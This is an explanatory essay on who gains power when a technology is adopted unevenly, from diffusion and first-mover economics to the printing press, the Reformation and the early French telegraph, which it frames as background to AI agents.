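# Who gains power when a powerful technology is adopted unevenly: from the printing press to AI agents

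## Why having a technology first can change who holds power

A capability-amplifying technology lets one person, firm or state do much more with the same effort. The printing press and the electric telegraph are early examples. More recent ones are algorithmic trading, in which computers decide on and place orders in financial markets, and cryptocurrency, digital money that runs without a central bank. The newest are AI agents, AI systems that use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. None of these technologies reached everyone at the same time. Some people had them years before their rivals, and some of those people became richer or more influential. It is harder to tell whether they did so because they were early. Research on innovation offers several useful ideas about this, along with a good deal of evidence that complicates the answer.

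Power is the ability to get one's way when others want something else, so it depends on how much a person has compared with them. If every merchant in a port doubles the cargo their ships can carry, the port grows richer but no merchant gains an advantage over the others. If only one merchant does so, the port gains much less, but that merchant can outbid the others for warehouses, crews and the harbor master's goodwill.

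It also matters who is early. An inventor works out a technology, a seller brings it to market, an early user has it while most rivals do not, and a late user gets it once it is ordinary. The marketing scholars Golder and Tellis (1993) give the example of the mainframe computer in *Pioneer Advantage*. Many groups worked on the underlying ideas during the Second World War. A team at the University of Pennsylvania built ENIAC, by most accounts the first working model. Remington-Rand made the first sale, a Univac for the US Census Bureau, in 1951. IBM entered two years later and dominated the market by 1955. The Census Bureau was the early user, but we cannot tell from IBM's sales figures whether it benefited from being early. The whole literature has this gap because it is mostly about sellers.

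An early adopter here is anyone who uses a technology while most rivals do not, regardless of who invented or sold it. The adopter's lead is the time from their first effective use until rivals catch up.

### How a technology spreads

The length of a lead depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology through a population over time. The sociologist Everett Rogers sorted adopters into five groups by how soon they take something up. His *Diffusion of Innovations* (1983) describes them as venturesome innovators, respectable early adopters, a deliberate early majority, a skeptical late majority and traditional laggards. *Diffusion of Innovation*, from the teaching publisher JoVE, lists their usual sizes as 2.5, 13.5, 34, 34 and 16 percent. These percentages come from cutting a bell curve at whole standard deviations from the average adoption date, so they carry no information about any particular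 technology. They are also shares of the people who eventually adopt, as Marketing Dictionary's *Adopter Categories* points out. The scheme therefore leaves out people who never get the technology, which is a serious omission if the question is who loses power.

Frank Bass, another marketing scholar, wanted to explain why adoption speeds up and then slows down. In *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), Bass assumed that people buy a new thing either on their own account or because others already have it, and tested the idea on sales of eleven consumer durables. The model is one equation:

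dN/dt = (p + qN/M)(M − N)

Here M is the number of people who will eventually adopt the technology and N is the number who have adopted it so far, so M − N people have yet to adopt. Each year, a fraction p + qN/M of them does. The constant p does not depend on what anyone else does, while qN/M grows as more people adopt.

With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, adopters arrive at a rate of 3 percent of the market a year at the start, when nobody has the product. Imitation then raises the rate to a peak of about 11 percent of the market a year after about 6.2 years (in general, ln(q/p)/(p + q)), when 46 percent have adopted. After that the rate falls, because too few people are left. On these numbers, Rogers's first two groups, 16 percent of the market, have the technology after about three years, and half the market has it after six and a half, so the first user is in the minority until then.

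The length of early adopters' lead depends heavily on p, the rate at which people adopt a technology unprompted. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of marketing research notes, puts the average p between 0.0007 and 0.03, and the average q, which measures adoption through imitation, between 0.38 and 0.53. With q at 0.38, lowering p from 0.03 to 0.001 moves the peak in new adoptions from 6 years to more than 15. When few people adopt unprompted, those few have the technology nearly to themselves for a long time.

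Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn (2007) note in *The Bass Model* that the basic model assumes a market of fixed size, in which anyone can meet anyone and word of mouth only encourages adoption. They also warn that forecasts based on past data run too high, because most of those data come from innovations that succeeded. The equation also has no term for a patent, a license, a guild or a seller who picks favored customers. This omission matters for the study of power because an enforced lead can last as long as the enforcement does.

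### Getting richer without producing more

Sometimes the advantage is getting news early. Suppose a trader knows that a good selling for 100 today will sell for 110 tomorrow. The trader buys one unit, sells it the next day and makes 10 that the seller would have made by waiting. This is a positional gain, meaning that it comes at the expense of rivals and not from greater total output.

In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1971) showed how a person can gain by learning something before others do. He imagined a community of identical people who own corn and trade claims on next year's supply. Each will have 200 units next year if conditions are good and 80 if they are bad, and everyone puts the chance of a good year at 60 percent. A claim on one unit of good-year corn costs 0.3 units of today's corn. A claim on one unit of bad-year corn costs 0.5,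 because corn will be scarce then. One person then learns for certain that the year will be good. That person sells claims on 80 units of bad-year corn, which will be worthless, for 40 units of today's corn and spends that on another 133 units of good-year corn. Their consumption next year rises from 200 to 333.

If everyone learns the same news at the same time, prices jump, nobody can find a buyer who hasn't heard, and everyone eats what they would have eaten anyway. So the community as a whole should pay nothing for the news, even though each member would pay a good deal to be the only one who has it.

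This result holds when people can only trade. When they can also invest, public news is useful to society because everyone can prepare for the coming year, but private news still isn't. In Hirshleifer's example, a person who invests one unit of corn today can choose to receive either 25 units if the year is good or 24 units if it is bad. At current prices, the good-year corn is worth 7.5 and the bad-year corn 12. Someone who secretly knows the year will be good therefore keeps investing for a bad year and sells the useless claims before anyone finds out. Production changes only when the news gets out, and the informed person has a reason to release it only after placing their bets.

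Hirshleifer called this kind of information foreknowledge, because nature would have revealed it sooner or later. Discovery is different, since nobody learns the melting point of an alloy until somebody makes the alloy. But a discoverer also has foreknowledge of how the discovery will affect prices. Eli Whitney patented the cotton gin in 1794 and spent years trying to stop infringers, mostly without success. He was also the first person to know that cotton land, warehouses and enslaved workers were about to change in value. He apparently made nothing from that knowledge, though Hirshleifer thought it very likely that others did.

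Several obstacles limit how much a person can profit from such knowledge. Speculators can bet only as much as they have or can raise, so a poor person with perfect foreknowledge may gain less than a rich person with a decent hunch. Anyone selling a secret must first convince the buyer that it is real. The price of cotton could also move for many reasons unrelated to the gin.

### When a short lead has a long effect

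Suppose two rivals start with 100 each. One gets a new technology and grows 25 percent a year for three years, while the other grows 5 percent. Then the second rival catches up on the technology, which stops being an advantage, and both grow 5 percent a year from then on. By the time the second catches up, they stand at 195 and 116. The first rival remains 1.69 times as large as the second, even though its technological lead lasted only three years.

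Suppose instead that the technology brings its first user an extra 20 a year, and the user spends it. When the rival catches up, the extra income stops, and the two are equal again because both still have their 100. Economists call this extra income a rent, meaning income above what it takes to keep someone in an activity. Rents usually exist because others cannot compete.

So a lasting gain requires the early user to invest the proceeds in something that keeps growing, and the rival not to grow faster later on. If the rival grows 6 percent a year and the leader 5, the gap closes in about 55 years, which is a long time for a firm but not very long for a state.

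*First Movers Advantages* (Montgomery and Lieberman, 1988), a review that popularized the term, found three sources of advantage over rivals for the firm that enters a market first. The firm can stay ahead in technology through experience or patents, it can take scarce assets before others do, and its customers may find it hard to switch. The review also listed four advantages of entering later: followers can free-ride on the pioneer's spending, they face much less uncertainty, a change in technology may give them a new way in, and the pioneer may be slow to adapt. In 1998, Montgomery and Lieberman added a fourth source of first-mover advantage, network effects, where a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, according to their 2012 handbook chapter, *First-mover/pioneer strategies*.

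Only some of the advantages of being first carry over from sellers to users. An early user can learn ahead of rivals and can secure a good site, a license or a reputation before they do. Switching costs protect the seller, but they may leave an early user stuck with the first version it bought.

Samsung's gains from being early did compound. Lieberman and Montgomery describe how the company was first to enter successive generations of memory chips, earned high profits on each while price competition was still weak, and invested the money in the next. But Samsung had first needed a large outside investment to build the necessary skills, so early entry alone doesn't explain its success. More often, the lead fades. One study they cite found that pioneers were more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years, and less profitable after that. Another study of 46 major product innovations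 found that the average time before a competitor entered fell from nearly 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

A shorter lead can have as large an effect, but the leader has to grow much faster. To open the same gap of 1.69 in one year instead of three, the leader in the example above would have to grow 77 percent in that year.

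### Who owns what the technology needs

A technological lead can also enrich someone other than the leader. The economist David Teece explained why in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a book chapter revised from his 1986 paper. Know-how almost never earns money alone. It needs complementary assets, which are the capital, skills, networks or legal rights that turn a technology into profit or influence. Some of these are generic, like the factory equipment that can make running shoes. Others are specialized, like the repair shops Mazda needed for its rotary engine, and nobody can acquire these quickly.

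Teece's main example is the CAT scanner, which builds cross-sectional images of the body from X-rays. The British company EMI developed it from its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield's work and began selling it in the United States in 1973. The machine was far more sophisticated than hospitals were used to, so they needed training, support and servicing that EMI could not supply. Competitors could take a scanner apart and copy its essential features. General Electric and Technicare already sold medical equipment and had staff who could service it. GE was taking orders by 1976, and by 1978 EMI had lost the lead. Hounsfield shared the Nobel Prize in 1979, the same year that the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to accept a rescuer. GE later bought what was left of the scanner business.

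Teece's argument is that EMI lost out because its technology was easy to copy and others owned the specialized assets it needed, and the argument depends on both conditions. With a strong patent, EMI would have had time to build a service network or find a partner. If the machine had needed only generic support, EMI could have hired it. Teece concludes that where imitation is easy and one owner has a complete monopoly on the specialized assets, that owner could in principle take all the profit.

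IBM was on the winning side of the same pattern with its personal computer, introduced in 1981. Neither the design nor the components were advanced for the time, but IBM had shipped more than 500,000 by the end of 1984. Timing also helped, because designs vary a great deal early in an industry's life, and a follower who arrives as buyers are settling on one can avoid the pioneer's mistakes.

Complementary assets, the other resources needed to profit from a technology, belong mostly to people who are already doing well. A new technology can therefore increase their power even when outsiders had it first.

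### How often pioneers fail

By the 1980s, many researchers believed that firms usually benefited from being first in a market. Their main evidence was the PIMS database, in which pioneers had an average market share of about 29 percent. Golder and Tellis doubted the data because PIMS covered only surviving firms and relied on companies to describe themselves. Fifty-two percent said they had been pioneers, including several competitors in the same market.

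Golder and Tellis used 450 articles and 125 books written at the time to find out who had really been first to sell in each product category. In the 36 categories where they could measure the results, 47 percent of the pioneers had failed. The pioneers' average market share was 10 percent, counting failures as zero, and only 11 percent of them still led their markets. Of the firms that led during each market's early growth, only 8 percent had failed, and their average share was 28 percent. These early leaders had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers.

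Researchers disagree about which companies count as pioneers. Golder and Tellis count 3M as the pioneer in copying machines and Xerox as a latecomer. Lieberman and Montgomery object that Xerox pioneered plain-paper copying, which they regard as a different market. The objection is reasonable, but Golder and Tellis anticipated it with a reasonable reply, that every leader is the pioneer of something if the categories are narrow enough. Counting Xerox as a pioneer would not change the result much, since it would raise the number of pioneers still in the lead from four to five out of 36.

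Market share does not measure profit, so a pioneer that vanished after ten good years may still have made its owners rich, as Golder and Tellis admit. But studies that look beyond market share do not show that pioneers have an advantage either. *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, published in UCLA Anderson Review in 2026, describes a 1997 analysis by Pieter VanderWerf and John Mahon, who found no evidence of an advantage once they set aside market share and several other questionable features of study design. Lieberman now says that "on balance, first-movers don't do well," though being first can still help in some circumstances.

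The failure of pioneering sellers is a good reason to doubt a general rule that the first to arrive wins, but it is weak evidence about how their customers fared. An office that bought an early 3M copier could make copies whether or not 3M went on to lead the market.

### Why famous cases mislead, and what a historian can do about it

The same research shows that people come to remember successful firms as the first and forget the firms that really were. This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a group only by the members that lasted. In the 1960s, for example, the magazine *Financial World* described Howard Johnson's as a pioneer of restaurant franchising and the most fabulous success among restaurant chains. Most readers today would guess that the description was of McDonald's.

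The size of survivorship bias can sometimes be measured. Among the pioneers that survived in Golder and Tellis's 36 categories, the average market share was 19 percent, against 10 percent for all pioneers. Leaving out the pioneers that failed therefore makes the reward for being first look nearly twice as large. Choosing the printing press or the telegraph as a case creates a similar bias, since people study those technologies because they mattered and rarely write about tools that a few people had early and gained nothing from.

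Selection bias is a separate problem that remains even when the failures are included. Suppose there are 50 strong firms that earn 20 each and 50 weak ones that earn 10 each, and a new technology makes no difference to anyone's income. Strong firms can afford to experiment, so 40 of them adopt it early, along with 10 of the weak ones. The early adopters earn 18 on average and the rest earn 12, so comparing the two groups would wrongly suggest that the technology raised incomes by half.

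Something like this may explain part of the old results on pioneers. Golder and Tellis point out that in one of the best-known PIMS studies, the pioneers' advantage disappeared, and even turned slightly negative, once the researchers took account of product quality, price, advertising and the number of competitors. But going first may be how a firm came to have the better product, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it was meant to isolate.

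Historians can test in several ways whether the technology caused the gap. They can look at the years before adoption, because if the future adopters were already pulling ahead, the technology did not start the gap. They can also compare adopters with equally rich and well-connected rivals who went without the technology. In the example above, the whole gap disappears in that comparison. Finally, they can check the timing. An advantage that came from being early should appear after adoption and be larger where the lead was longer. If it existed only because rivals lacked the technology, it should also fade as they catch up.

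The most convincing evidence comes from accidents in which something unrelated to a person's or town's strength decided who got the technology first. Such accidents are rare and never perfectly random, but geography sometimes provides one. The economist Jeremiah Dittmar treated a city's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg set up his press, as this kind of accident.

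## The printing press, 1450 to 1650

### The first printers

Around 1450 Johannes Gutenberg, who came from a family of goldsmiths in the German city of Mainz, worked out how to print books with movable metal type, small blocks that each had one raised letter. A printer arranged the blocks into a page, inked them, pressed them onto sheet after sheet of paper, and then took the page apart to set the next one. Casting the letters was the hard part because it took an exact mixture of lead, tin and antimony, and printers guarded the recipe. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) reports finding no published description of the process earlier than one from 1540.

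Gutenberg had the printing process before anyone else but still lost his business. He had to pay for type, wages, paper and parchment long before he could sell a book, so he borrowed. According to the Morgan, a museum and library in New York, the moneylender Johann Fust lent him 800 gulden at 6 percent and put another 800 into a partnership for "the work of the books." By November 1455 Fust was suing for his money and the interest. Nobody knows exactly how the case ended, but Fust seems to have taken over the printing shop, which Gutenberg had put up as collateral. Gutenberg had the know-how, but he depended on Fust for capital, the complementary asset he needed most. He probably ran a second press in Mainz, and the archbishop later gave him a pension, with food, wine and clothing, so he did not end up destitute.

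Johannes of Speyer, a printer who came to Venice from Mainz, tried to secure his lead by law. In September 1469 the Venetian government gave him the sole right to print in Venice and its territories for five years. Kostylo (2008), in *Commentary on Johannes of Speyer's monopoly 1469*, calls this the first known printing privilege granted by a European government. Johannes died within months, and the government did not extend the right to his brother, who carried on the business. Historians disagree about how much the monopoly mattered while it lasted. In 1470 about a dozen printers opened shops in Rome and other Italian cities but only two did so in Venice, which suggests that the monopoly kept competitors away. Another view is that the government intended it more as an honor than as a strict ban on competitors. Many printers soon came to Venice, and historians can name at least fifty who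 worked there between 1469 and 1480.

Venice had too many printers. By 1473 people were complaining that books had flooded the city. Printers had all chosen the same safe titles, the Latin and Greek classics, and they pirated one another's editions. An edition that didn't sell was an expensive mistake. A Bible printed in Venice in 1478, in 930 copies, cost 450 to 500 ducats in paper and labor, at a time when a typesetter could hope to earn 50 or 60 ducats a year. Many presses closed after one or two editions. A few early arrivals made good careers, such as Nicholas Jenson, who had worked at the French royal mint. Most of the others gained little from their early start because anyone could enter the trade and copy their books. From the 1490s printers regularly asked the government for monopolies on single titles, and by 1526 they had obtained at least 254. These monopolies restored some of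 the profits that printers had lost to competition.

Readers did much better than printers. Between 1450 and 1500, the price of books fell by about two-thirds.

### Cities that had a press early

By 1500 printers had set up presses in 205 of the 1,811 European cities that Dittmar counted, or about one in nine. Most of these printers were Germans who had learned the trade from Gutenberg's circle or from its former apprentices. They traveled looking for a town with readers and a backer with money, and where they settled depended largely on chance. Forty of Europe's hundred largest cities still had no press in 1500.

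Dittmar found that cities that got a press in the 1400s grew 60 percent faster between 1500 and 1600 than otherwise similar cities. He combined three catalogs of early printing with a database of city populations. He used population growth as a sign of prosperity because records of income or wages exist for only a few cities in this period. More people died in cities than were born there, so a city could grow only by attracting migrants, who mostly went where they could earn a living.

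Dittmar's headline figure is one of several estimates, which vary a great deal with the method. The lowest is that printing cities grew about 20 percentage points more than other cities in the century after 1500. It compares 495 cities and allows for their size, their access to the sea or a navigable river, and whether they had a university, a royal court or secure property rights. The same comparison for the century before 1500 shows an advantage of about 7 points, too small to distinguish from zero, so the printing cities had not clearly been growing faster beforehand.

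The highest estimate, 78 percentage points, uses distance from Mainz. Cities close to Mainz were more likely to get a press early because printers reached them sooner. If distance from Mainz affected a city's growth in no other way, a researcher can use it to predict each city's chance of an early press and measure only the growth associated with that prediction. This removes the effect of printers choosing promising cities. As a check, Dittmar repeated the exercise with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and none of them gave a significant effect.

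The estimate of 20 points is safer than the higher figure for two reasons. First, the higher figure is very imprecise, with the usual margin of error running from almost no effect to a tripling of population relative to similar cities. Second, the evidence that distance from Mainz did not matter before printing is weaker than it appears. Dittmar's estimate of the link between closeness to Mainz and growth is slightly larger for 1400–1500 than for 1500–1600, and the earlier estimate is not statistically significant only because it is less precise. The region around Mainz may already have been doing well for other reasons.

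Nearly all of the gain also seems to have gone to ports. Among cities with complete population records, Dittmar compared 16 ports that had an early press with 29 that did not. His estimate implies that if a port without a press doubled in size over the century, a similar port with one would have grown eightfold. Few cities of any kind grew that much, which suggests that 16 ports are too few for a reliable estimate. For inland cities, the estimated advantage is about 10 percent, which could easily be chance.

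Still, it makes sense that ports would gain more, because merchants with a harbor could do more with the commercial knowledge that printing spread. The new books included hundreds of manuals that taught merchants how to work out interest, exchange rates and shares of profit. The first known printed mathematics book, the *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, was for young people going into trade. Printers also can't simply have been choosing cities that were about to boom, because ports were less likely than inland cities to get a press.

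People elsewhere could in principle buy the same books, but books were heavy and damp ruined them. In the late 1500s, carrying them about 360 kilometers overland added 20 percent to their price. Pamphlets, price lists and other cheap local printing hardly traveled.

Among cities with complete records, those with early presses grew about 40 percent more than the others in the 1500s. The estimated differences for the next two centuries are smaller, and neither is statistically significant. The printing cities seem to have kept the people they gained during their lead, but they did not clearly grow faster once others had caught up.

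### Did Europe gain, or only some cities?

The economic historian Gregory Clark found no sign that printing raised productivity in the economy as a whole. He argued that its effect was too small to measure because books were such a small part of what people bought. Clark and Dittmar could both be right if printing cities grew by drawing migrants who would otherwise have gone to other towns. Those cities would have gained on their rivals, partly at the rivals' expense, while Europe as a whole might have gained little. Dittmar calculates that printing accounted for between 18 and 68 percent of European city growth in the 1500s, but this assumes that a press in one city did not slow growth in others. Dittmar gives some evidence for the assumption. Without it, the calculation is a much weaker guide to Europe's total growth.

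The population data are also rough. They give one number per city per century, pieced together from censuses, tax records and archaeology. They include only places that reached 5,000 inhabitants at some point before 1800, so they may leave out small towns that got a press but did not grow, which is a form of survivorship bias.

### What printers chose to print

Dittmar and Seabold (2019), in *New media and competition*, studied what printers published between 1454 and 1600 and how many competed in each city. Printing had high fixed costs and low running costs. In 1483, for example, one press paid three florins to set each twenty pages of Plato in type and then printed almost a thousand copies. A good scribe charged one florin for a single copy of twenty pages. Trades with such costs tend to have few firms, and Dittmar and Seabold found that nearly 40 percent of printing cities had only one,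 while only a little over 20 percent had five or more.

Competition between printers made books much cheaper for readers. When one more printer entered a city, book prices fell by 25 percent, according to the researchers' summary for LSE Business Review. Prices fell even more when a city went from one printer to several.

Dittmar and Seabold used the deaths of printers to study how competition affected the books themselves. A simple comparison of cities could mislead, because lively cities may have attracted both more printers and more interesting books. Local printers often agreed not to compete, and a master printer's death tended to break up these arrangements and let newcomers in. Since the timing of these deaths was generally unrelated to the book market, what happened afterward is reasonable evidence of the effect of competition.

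They found that cities where printers produced more business manuals grew faster, while other kinds of printing had no robust connection with growth. This makes Dittmar's earlier result easier to believe because it supports the explanation about merchants. It also narrows that result, since an early press used for sermons would not be expected to make a city grow faster.

Professors were among the clearest winners. Before printing, the median professor at an Italian university earned about as much as a skilled worker, although a few highly paid professors raised the average to 70 to 90 percent above a skilled worker's pay. After printing reached Italy in the late 1460s and 1470s, professors' salaries rose sharply, most of all in sciences such as anatomy and astronomy. Dittmar and Seabold attribute the rise to print giving scholars a much larger audience, which led universities and governments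 to bid for those with the best reputations. The timing fits, but these were also the decades of the Italian Renaissance, and the salary comparison does not separate the effect of printing from that of the Renaissance as well as the printers' deaths separate the effect of competition from that of demand.

The pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers hardly changed over these centuries, so this was a gain for people who were already highly educated. There were exceptions, such as Thomas Platter. Born in 1499, he wandered across Europe without money, started formal schooling at 18 and worked as a rope maker in Zurich to pay for books. He taught himself Greek and Hebrew and became a wealthy schoolmaster, professor and printer.

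### Luther's lead

The Catholic Church was one of the first institutions to use the press. In 1454 and 1455 a printer in Mainz, probably Gutenberg, printed indulgences, certificates that promised remission of punishment for sins. They were meant to raise money for a war against the Turks. The first press outside Germany opened in 1465 in a monastery near Rome, under the patronage of a cardinal. By the time Martin Luther, a friar and professor at Wittenberg, attacked the sale of indulgences in 1517, the Church had been using the press for more than sixty years.

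Luther's advantage therefore lay in how he used the press, not in the technology itself: he wrote short, cheap pamphlets in German for people who had never been asked their opinion on religion. A typical pamphlet ran to about 32 pages and cost about as much as a hen, or a third of a journeyman's daily wage (Edwards, 1994, *Printing, Propaganda, and Martin Luther*). Others, including supporters of Emperor Maximilian, had tried something similar, but on a much smaller scale. German-speaking printers produced about 10,000 editions of pamphlets between 1500 and 1530, nearly three-quarters of them between 1520 and 1526. Luther wrote about 20 percent of the total.

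Between 1518 and 1544, printers issued at least 2,551 editions of Luther's works in German, not counting his Bible translation. They issued 514 editions of works by all the Catholic writers who argued against the Reformation, a ratio of nearly five to one. Much of Luther's writing was sermons and devotional advice, and Edwards puts the ratio at about five to three if only his attacks on Catholicism are counted.

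Luther did not have to pay for this campaign. There was almost no copyright, and moving books was expensive, so when a pamphlet sold well in Wittenberg, printers in Augsburg or Strasbourg printed their own editions and kept the profits. Up to 1525, each first edition of a work by Luther had almost six reprints on average. Such piracy had ruined printers in Venice, but it suited Luther because he wanted influence and did not mind who made the money.

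Luther also benefited from competition among printers. Dittmar and Seabold found in *Media, markets and institutional change* that more Protestant works appeared in cities where more printing firms competed in 1517. City councils were at first hostile to the reformers, and usually one printer in each city had the contract for the council's notices and decrees. That printer could lose the contract by publishing Luther, so the work was more attractive to the other printers, who could profit from a bestseller without that risk. In Strasbourg all five major firms printed Protestant works, including one run by a committed Catholic. Dittmar and Seabold again used the deaths of printers, this time from just before 1517, to check that competition was not simply a sign of a city already inclined to reform.

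### Could pamphlets move people who could not read?

Very few people could read. Edwards puts literacy at around 5 percent for Germany as a whole and perhaps 30 percent in the cities, where only a tenth of the population lived. Some historians therefore conclude that sermons and conversation spread the Reformation and that print played a minor part.

Edwards replies that preachers got much of their material from pamphlets. Mattheus Zell, a preacher in Strasbourg, wrote in 1523 that he had already taught the ideas in his book aloud to more than three thousand people. Characters in the pamphlets urge one another to have books read to them. This evidence suggests that pamphlets reached people who didn't buy them. It also means that printing and preaching worked together, so it is hard to say how much either would have achieved alone.

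The economist Jared Rubin tried to measure the effect of printing on the Reformation in *Printing and Protestants* (2014), using distance from Mainz as Dittmar did. Cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1600. The method's assumption is harder to accept here than in Dittmar's study of city growth, because a city near Mainz was also near many other German towns that took up the Reformation, and people could copy their neighbors without reading anything.

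There is good evidence that German rulers considered their neighbors' choices when deciding whether to become Protestant. *Adopting a new religion* (Cantoni 2011) examines when German territories converted. For much of the sixteenth century nobody knew whether the emperor would tolerate Protestantism, so converting was less risky for a lord if a strong neighbor had already done it. Cantoni concludes that this mattered more than the supply of preachers or knowledge of the new ideas. His conclusion is compatible with the findings about printers, since a city council facing angry citizens was making a different decision from a prince watching his neighbors. But it suggests that print could lead a territory to consider the Reformation without determining whether the territory adopted it.

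### Why the Church answered slowly

In 1524 the printers of Leipzig complained through their city council that they were about to lose "house, home, and all their livelihood." Their ruler, Duke Georg of Saxony, had banned Protestant works. The printers had plenty of Catholic works but said they could not even give them away.

Catholic writers struggled partly because they wrote for a different audience. About three-fifths of their works against the Reformation were in Latin, which only clergy and other educated people could read, while more than four-fifths of Luther's editions were in German. Catholic writers avoided a popular audience partly on principle. The Church had already condemned Luther, and arguing with him in public would have meant admitting that the question was still open. They also believed that ordinary people should not judge doctrine, which was awkward to argue in a pamphlet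 addressed to them.

Luther's opponents also had to explain his views in order to answer them. Thomas Murner, a Franciscan friar and satirist in Strasbourg, even translated one of Luther's most radical Latin works into German. Edwards thinks Murner expected the translation to discredit Luther. Printers reissued it many times, and presumably it did not put off every buyer.

The Church did little to help the writers who defended it. Its leaders thought mainly about enforcement. Johannes Eck, one of Luther's best-known opponents, at first advised the pope to burn Lutheran pamphlets and appoint inquisitors, and did not mention publishing replies. In the 1520s several people proposed paying Catholic writers, but nothing came of the proposals until the mid-1530s, and the Church had no organized campaign until the second half of the century. In the early decades Duke Georg, a layman, supported four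 of the six leading Catholic authors. When he died in 1539, his territory became Protestant and its Catholic printing stopped.

The Church could have afforded all the presses it wanted, but it was slow to use them as Luther did because doing so would have undermined the authority it was trying to defend.

### Who gained power

A good deal of the power and wealth that the Church lost went to rulers rather than to Luther or his printers. Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman explain this in *Religious Competition and Reallocation* (2018) as a change in bargaining power. Rulers relied on the Church to make their rule seem legitimate, and in return they let it control a great deal of property. Once there were two churches to choose from, rulers could get the same legitimacy while giving the church less in return. They closed monasteries and took over enormous amounts of wealth.

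Princes could do this because they already had officials, courts and soldiers. Printing helped weaken their rival, and they were in the best position to benefit, though few of them had made significant early use of the press.

### What censorship achieved and what it cost

Duke Georg's ban shows that a determined ruler could curb the printing of Luther's works in his own territory, but the business went to printers elsewhere. Leipzig had been the leading publisher of Luther's works, with 156 editions up to 1520, but it produced only 15 in the next five years. Over the same period, the number of editions rose from 113 to 300 in Wittenberg and from 4 to 161 in Erfurt, and the total for all German-speaking cities more than doubled.

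Censorship worked better when the Church applied it across many territories at once. From the mid-1500s, Catholic authorities issued indexes, or lists of banned books. Sascha Becker, Francisco Pino and Jordi Vidal-Robert found in *Freedom of the Press?* (2021) that this censorship reduced the printing of banned authors and slowed both the spread of knowledge and the growth of cities. The lists covered works on science and the arts as well as Protestant theology.

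Booksellers bore some of the cost directly. In 1568, a bookseller from Brescia who had lost money when the Inquisition banned books already in stock complained that books in use one year "next year are good only to throw to the fish."

### Violence

In 1524 and 1525 peasants across southern and central Germany rose against their lords, whose armies killed tens of thousands of them. Catholic writers blamed Luther. He had written about Christian freedom, meaning freedom of the soul, but many peasants understood it as freedom from serfdom. Luther sided with the princes. Print helped the peasants organize, and their best-known list of demands, the Twelve Articles, went through more than twenty editions in a few months. But serfdom and heavy dues were real grievances, and peasants had risen in large numbers before printing existed, as in England in 1381. The peasants lost despite their access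 to the press because the lords had cavalry and artillery.

During the Thirty Years' War, from 1618 to 1648, parts of northeastern Germany lost as much as 30 percent of their population, and the output of German presses fell by about 80 percent. Over the three centuries after 1500, German cities with early presses grew more slowly than those without, and the same was true in the Netherlands, where Catholics and Protestants also fought for decades. Dittmar points out that print had helped create the religious division, so we cannot treat the religious wars as bad luck that interrupted the benefits of printing.

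Print was one of several causes of the Thirty Years' War, which began a century after Luther's protest. The war was also about how much power the emperor should have over the German princes, and Catholic France eventually joined on the Protestant side.

Print may also have contributed to the witch trials, in which European courts executed around 45,000 people. In 1485 Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican friar, tried to hold witch trials in Innsbruck, but the local bishop stopped them and told him to leave. Two years later Kramer published the *Malleus Maleficarum*, a manual for finding and prosecuting witches. The printed book could reach judges far beyond Innsbruck. *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe* (Kerice Doten-Snitker, Steven Pfaff and Yuan Hsiao, 2024) compares the dates of witch-hunting manuals with the dates of trials in 553 cities between 1400 and 1679. Trials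 increased after new editions of the *Malleus* appeared, and cities were more likely to start holding them when neighboring cities had done so.

The order of events suggests that the book spread the practice, but does not prove it. Printers published what they expected to sell, so a new edition might have been a response to growing fear of witches. The worst persecutions came about a century after the first edition, so the manual alone cannot have caused them. The influence of neighboring cities helps explain the delay, since a practice that spreads from city to city takes time to become common.

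### The Ottoman delay

Most European rulers let printing spread and worried about it later. The Ottoman sultans, who governed much of southeastern Europe and the Middle East from Istanbul, did not authorize printing in Turkish, then written in Arabic script, until 1727. They had quickly adopted cannons and firearms, so a general dislike of foreign inventions cannot explain the delay.

Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin offer a different explanation in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (2012). Rulers can collect taxes more cheaply when people accept them as legitimate. The sultans got much of their legitimacy from Muslim religious scholars, who owed their influence to their control of religious learning. Cheap books would have weakened the scholars and indirectly reduced the sultan's revenue, whereas better cannons threatened neither. European rulers had come to depend less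 on the Church by 1450, so they had less reason to protect it from printing, and the Church could not have stopped the presses alone. The theory also fits the presence of Jewish printers in Istanbul from 1493, since Hebrew books did not compete with Muslim scholars.

Some historians doubt that the sultans refused printing. Kathryn Schwartz argues in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017) that the evidence for an early ban comes from later European writers, and that nobody has produced the decrees. Perhaps few people wanted printed books. Readers valued handwriting, many scribes made a living from it, and Arabic script needs far more pieces of type than the Latin alphabet.

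Events after 1727 give some support to this view. The first authorized Turkish press, founded by İbrahim Müteferrika, published only 17 titles by 1742, fewer than one would expect if readers had been waiting nearly three centuries for printed books. But his permit did not cover religious works, which were probably the books most readers wanted.

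## The telegraph in markets and news, 1790s to 1900

Printing spread through private workshops that rulers struggled to control, but the first national telegraph belonged to a government. The French inventor Claude Chappe opened its first line, between Paris and Lille, in 1794. It used no electricity. Towers stood 8 to 10 kilometers apart, each with three jointed arms. The operator at each tower watched the neighboring one through a telescope and copied the position of its arms, so the network stopped in fog and darkness. According to Musée de La Poste, the French postal museum, a message from Paris could reach Toulon in three hours by 1838, compared with a week by post.

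Chappe proposed selling merchants early news of ship arrivals and exchange rates, but the government accepted only his idea of telegraphing the national lottery results. *French Optical Telegraphy, 1793-1855* (Field, 1994) explains that the state was losing money to local speculators, who kept taking bets after the provincial betting offices closed and before the results arrived from Paris. Faster results brought that money back to the state.

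### The Blanc brothers

François and Joseph Blanc were bankers who traded government bonds in Bordeaux. News of the Paris market took several days to arrive by mail coach, and some traders used carrier pigeons to get it sooner. In 1834 the Blancs bribed a telegraph operator in Tours, on the line from Paris to Bordeaux, to add errors to government messages.

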